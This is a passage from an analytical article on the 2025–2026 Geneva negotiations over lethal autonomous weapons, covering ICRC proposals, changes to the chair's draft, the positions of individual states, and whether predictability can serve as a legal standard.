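Moyes's rule requires users to know what falls inside a target profile. This is easy for a mine that goes off at 150 kg, but users of a learned profile know only how the software responded to the objects in its tests. A strict reading of the rule would exclude most learned profiles, while a looser reading would require only testing the profile and telling users the results.

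### What the ICRC wants to prohibit

The ICRC proposed two additions to the Geneva text in August 2026. One would prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty, but the proposal covers weapons "designed or used" this way. For autonomous weapons, this would settle the dispute about tilt rods. If a crew set the threshold of an anti-vehicle munition so low that a cyclist could trigger it, the prohibition would apply even if the designer intended the munition only for vehicles.

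Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC cites the risk of use outside the battlefield. Police and security forces might acquire these weapons, but human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain or modify the weapons.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status seldom changes. The restriction applies to what users aim at, so a munition sent to attack tanks would comply even if its profile also matched some tractors. Another rule would have to address such errors.

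The ICRC has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it treats as an application of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It repeated the call in November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### How the Geneva text changed

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The December 2025 version prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also called on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes, and to ensure that a weapon could be deactivated in time or would disable itself.

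Another measure in that draft would bar a weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This resembles Moyes's rule against changing profiles but may be weaker. Suppose a commander orders a munition to attack tanks in a valley until noon, and during the flight it learns to recognise tanks under a new kind of camouflage net. Its target profile has changed even though the order is the same. The draft prohibits this only if the profile counts as a mission parameter and the change is significant.

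The December draft did not contain the word "predictable". By July 2026 the chair's text required the weapon's operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. The revision he circulated on 3 September kept these terms, though a United Nations transcript shows Chile complaining that explainability no longer had equal standing with the other three. The group adopted its report the following night without any of the four, according to Human Rights Watch, which says Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening the text.

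UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch's account, the chair's explanations and a statement Türkiye made hours before the adoption indicate how the report differs from the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Probably still a ban, phrased with "must" |
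| Predictability and reliability | No mention | No mention, after both appeared in the drafts between |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Similar rule, probably limited to "material" changes |
| People's role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Provision deleted |
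| Design and development | Rules apply to both, as well as to use | References deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders give them "due regard" | Reference deleted |

Human Rights Watch also says the report narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of war. The chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (a transcript of a preparatory meeting) is a little broader, describing a requirement to comply with international law "applicable in armed conflict". Both wordings offer little protection against the police use that worries the ICRC.

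According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair said he removed the provision on manufacture and transfer because several delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would have weakened existing duties. He thought the provision could return in later negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba and New Zealand regretted its removal but were willing to keep working towards agreement. Norway called the revised text a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept anything weaker.

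### Which weapons the report describes

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes the weapons its rules concern. A United Nations transcript shows that on 4 September the chair recorded a reading in which the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. On this reading, a Mini Harpy would fit the description because it has a fully autonomous mode, even if its crew always used the supervised one.

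The chair's distinction between a specific group of targets and a general class is harder to apply. If scouts find twelve tanks parked in a wood and a commander sends a munition to destroy any one of them, the munition falls outside the description because the commander has chosen the group. If the commander instead sets the same munition to attack any tank within 10 km, it falls within the description because the munition determines which objects belong to the class.

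The distinction makes sense because someone has looked at the wood. But the munition has the same target profile and threshold in both attacks, and if the tanks drive off and a tractor drives in, it may strike the tractor. Commanders could also describe a group that the weapon can't recognise, such as the tanks of a particular brigade spread across a province, because a sensor that detects tanks can't identify their brigade. On the chair's reading, this should count as a class, since the weapon would have to select which tanks to attack. The boundary would be clearer if the exclusion applied only to a group whose location someone had confirmed shortly before the attack.

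### Why governments disagree

The United States objects mainly to creating new law by accident. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate accepted the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but opposed a separate prohibition because other rules already covered them. The objection has some merit, since a lawyer may argue that a second provision expressing the same duty in different words must add something. But it also implies that the ban would place no new limits on a state that follows the law, which makes it harder to see why the group shouldn't state it.

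Russia told the same meeting that it didn't understand what "predictability", "traceability" and "explainability" meant or how anyone would apply them, but it offered to help define them. At the preparatory meeting, it said that the law of war already applied in full, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how people control these weapons. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

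Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations. It isn't a party to Additional Protocol I and didn't want the word "must" to bind it to that treaty's rules indirectly. It also recorded that the rule on mission parameters doesn't prevent a weapon from acting on its own within limits a person has already authorised, and that the report doesn't require states to share source code or training data. Türkiye wants the group's work to stay a record of common ground and opposes using it as the basis for a treaty.

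The dispute about human control is partly about speed. According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore said air defences have only seconds to respond to incoming threats, so a duty to give effect to human judgement throughout an operation would be impossible to fulfil. Israel objected that the phrase "human judgment and control" suggests continuous supervision, when people can also exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate a weapon. The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon. But the law does require people to control the weapon's effects, so the ICRC insisted that the limits on targets, time and area could not be optional.

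Austria argues that a treaty is needed because each country will otherwise interpret the law in its own way. States have adopted different standards of certainty for attacks, which supports this argument. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty to do more than restate existing law. It told the expert group that users must understand how a weapon functions, and that weapons that target people could reproduce racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people.

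These positions don't exactly match whether a country makes such weapons. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, gave the fullest defence of the four deleted terms. Its delegate argued that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that the judgement means little unless the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. After a strike, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was responsible.

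### Two more years

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Human Rights Watch reported 76 by early September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement that Anews reported. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

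Before the Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States wanted any negotiations to last five years, the ICRC and campaign groups wanted to finish in one, and France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding measures. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the overnight session that produced a deal, describes these proposals and reports that Russia slowed the conference by objecting to observers and to unrelated passages.

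On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will develop the text and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. In HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, the legal scholar Rain Liivoja said nobody had wanted the decision but everyone could grudgingly live with it.

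If states again fail to reach consensus in the CCW, willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions after the CCW produced weaker rules or none. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A separate treaty could contain the ICRC's prohibitions in full, but it would probably not bind some of the states most likely to use the weapons. The recent withdrawals show that members may also leave when they feel threatened.

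### Could "predictable" work as a legal standard?

Russia's complaint that the word "predictable" is unclear is partly justified. According to the United Nations, an Australian delegate who accepted the draft also said that its terms have separate technical meanings, which makes them hard to combine in a legal text. If "predictable" means that users know exactly what a weapon will strike and when, the rule would prohibit every weapon that searches for its own targets. Singapore argued that the law has never required perfect prediction, because the legal test is based on the effects people expect from a weapon in normal use.

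A standard could instead set a maximum error rate, as the 1996 protocol does for mines that fail to deactivate. It might allow one wrongful match in 10,000 civilian vehicles, but a munition could meet that limit on a test range in one country and exceed it in another. The limit for mines avoids this problem because a mine's battery runs down in either country. Numerical limits suit the parts of a weapon's behaviour that depend little on the surroundings, such as how long it may search, how many times it may strike and how often its self-destruct mechanism may fail.

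For the match itself, a rule could require users to have good grounds for their forecast. Canada proposed a similar standard with the phrase "effects that can be reasonably anticipated". Under such a rule, the commander responsible would have to record before launch what the weapon was likely to strike, where, for how long and with what chance of error. These estimates would have to be based on tests in similar conditions and recent information about the area.

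Suppose commanders estimate a 1% chance of a wrongful strike on each mission. Over 200 missions, they should expect about two. If there are eight, the estimate was almost certainly too low, since a true rate of 1% would produce eight or more in only about one in a thousand sets of 200 missions. The armed force would then have to stop using the munition in those conditions or correct its estimate. A single wrongful strike is a much weaker sign of a bad estimate, so a court would have to examine the evidence the commander had at the time. Courts already do this when they ask whether a precaution was feasible or what harm an attacker expected.

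This standard works only if someone counts the wrongful strikes, including those behind enemy lines, and new weapons have no record to check. A predictable weapon can also be unacceptable. For example, the user of a munition that attacks every bus it encounters can predict the result very well. The rule therefore has to limit the harm too, so it needs wording such as "anticipated and limited" rather than "predictable" alone.

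For that reason, the deletion of "predictable" in September matters less than it may seem, provided that the new instrument keeps the rule on effects. A neural network that nobody can explain might satisfy that rule in an empty stretch of sea, while a simple mine on an unfenced path might not. This fits the evidence from accidents, in which the setting mattered as much as the technology. The loss of "traceable" and "explainable" is more serious because, without a record of what the sensor detected and why the weapon fired, investigators may be unable to tell whether a wrongful strike came from a bad forecast, a fault or an order.

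Outsiders would struggle to enforce any such rule. They can't work out a munition's error rate from its wreckage, although they can dig up a mine and measure the weight that sets it off. Türkiye doesn't want to share software or training data, and Russia told the expert group that even a duty to maintain effective internal investigations would interfere in states' domestic affairs. Each armed force's own testers and lawyers would therefore have to apply the standard. That is a reason to write the limits on time, area and number of strikes as figures that other states can compare with what the weapon did.
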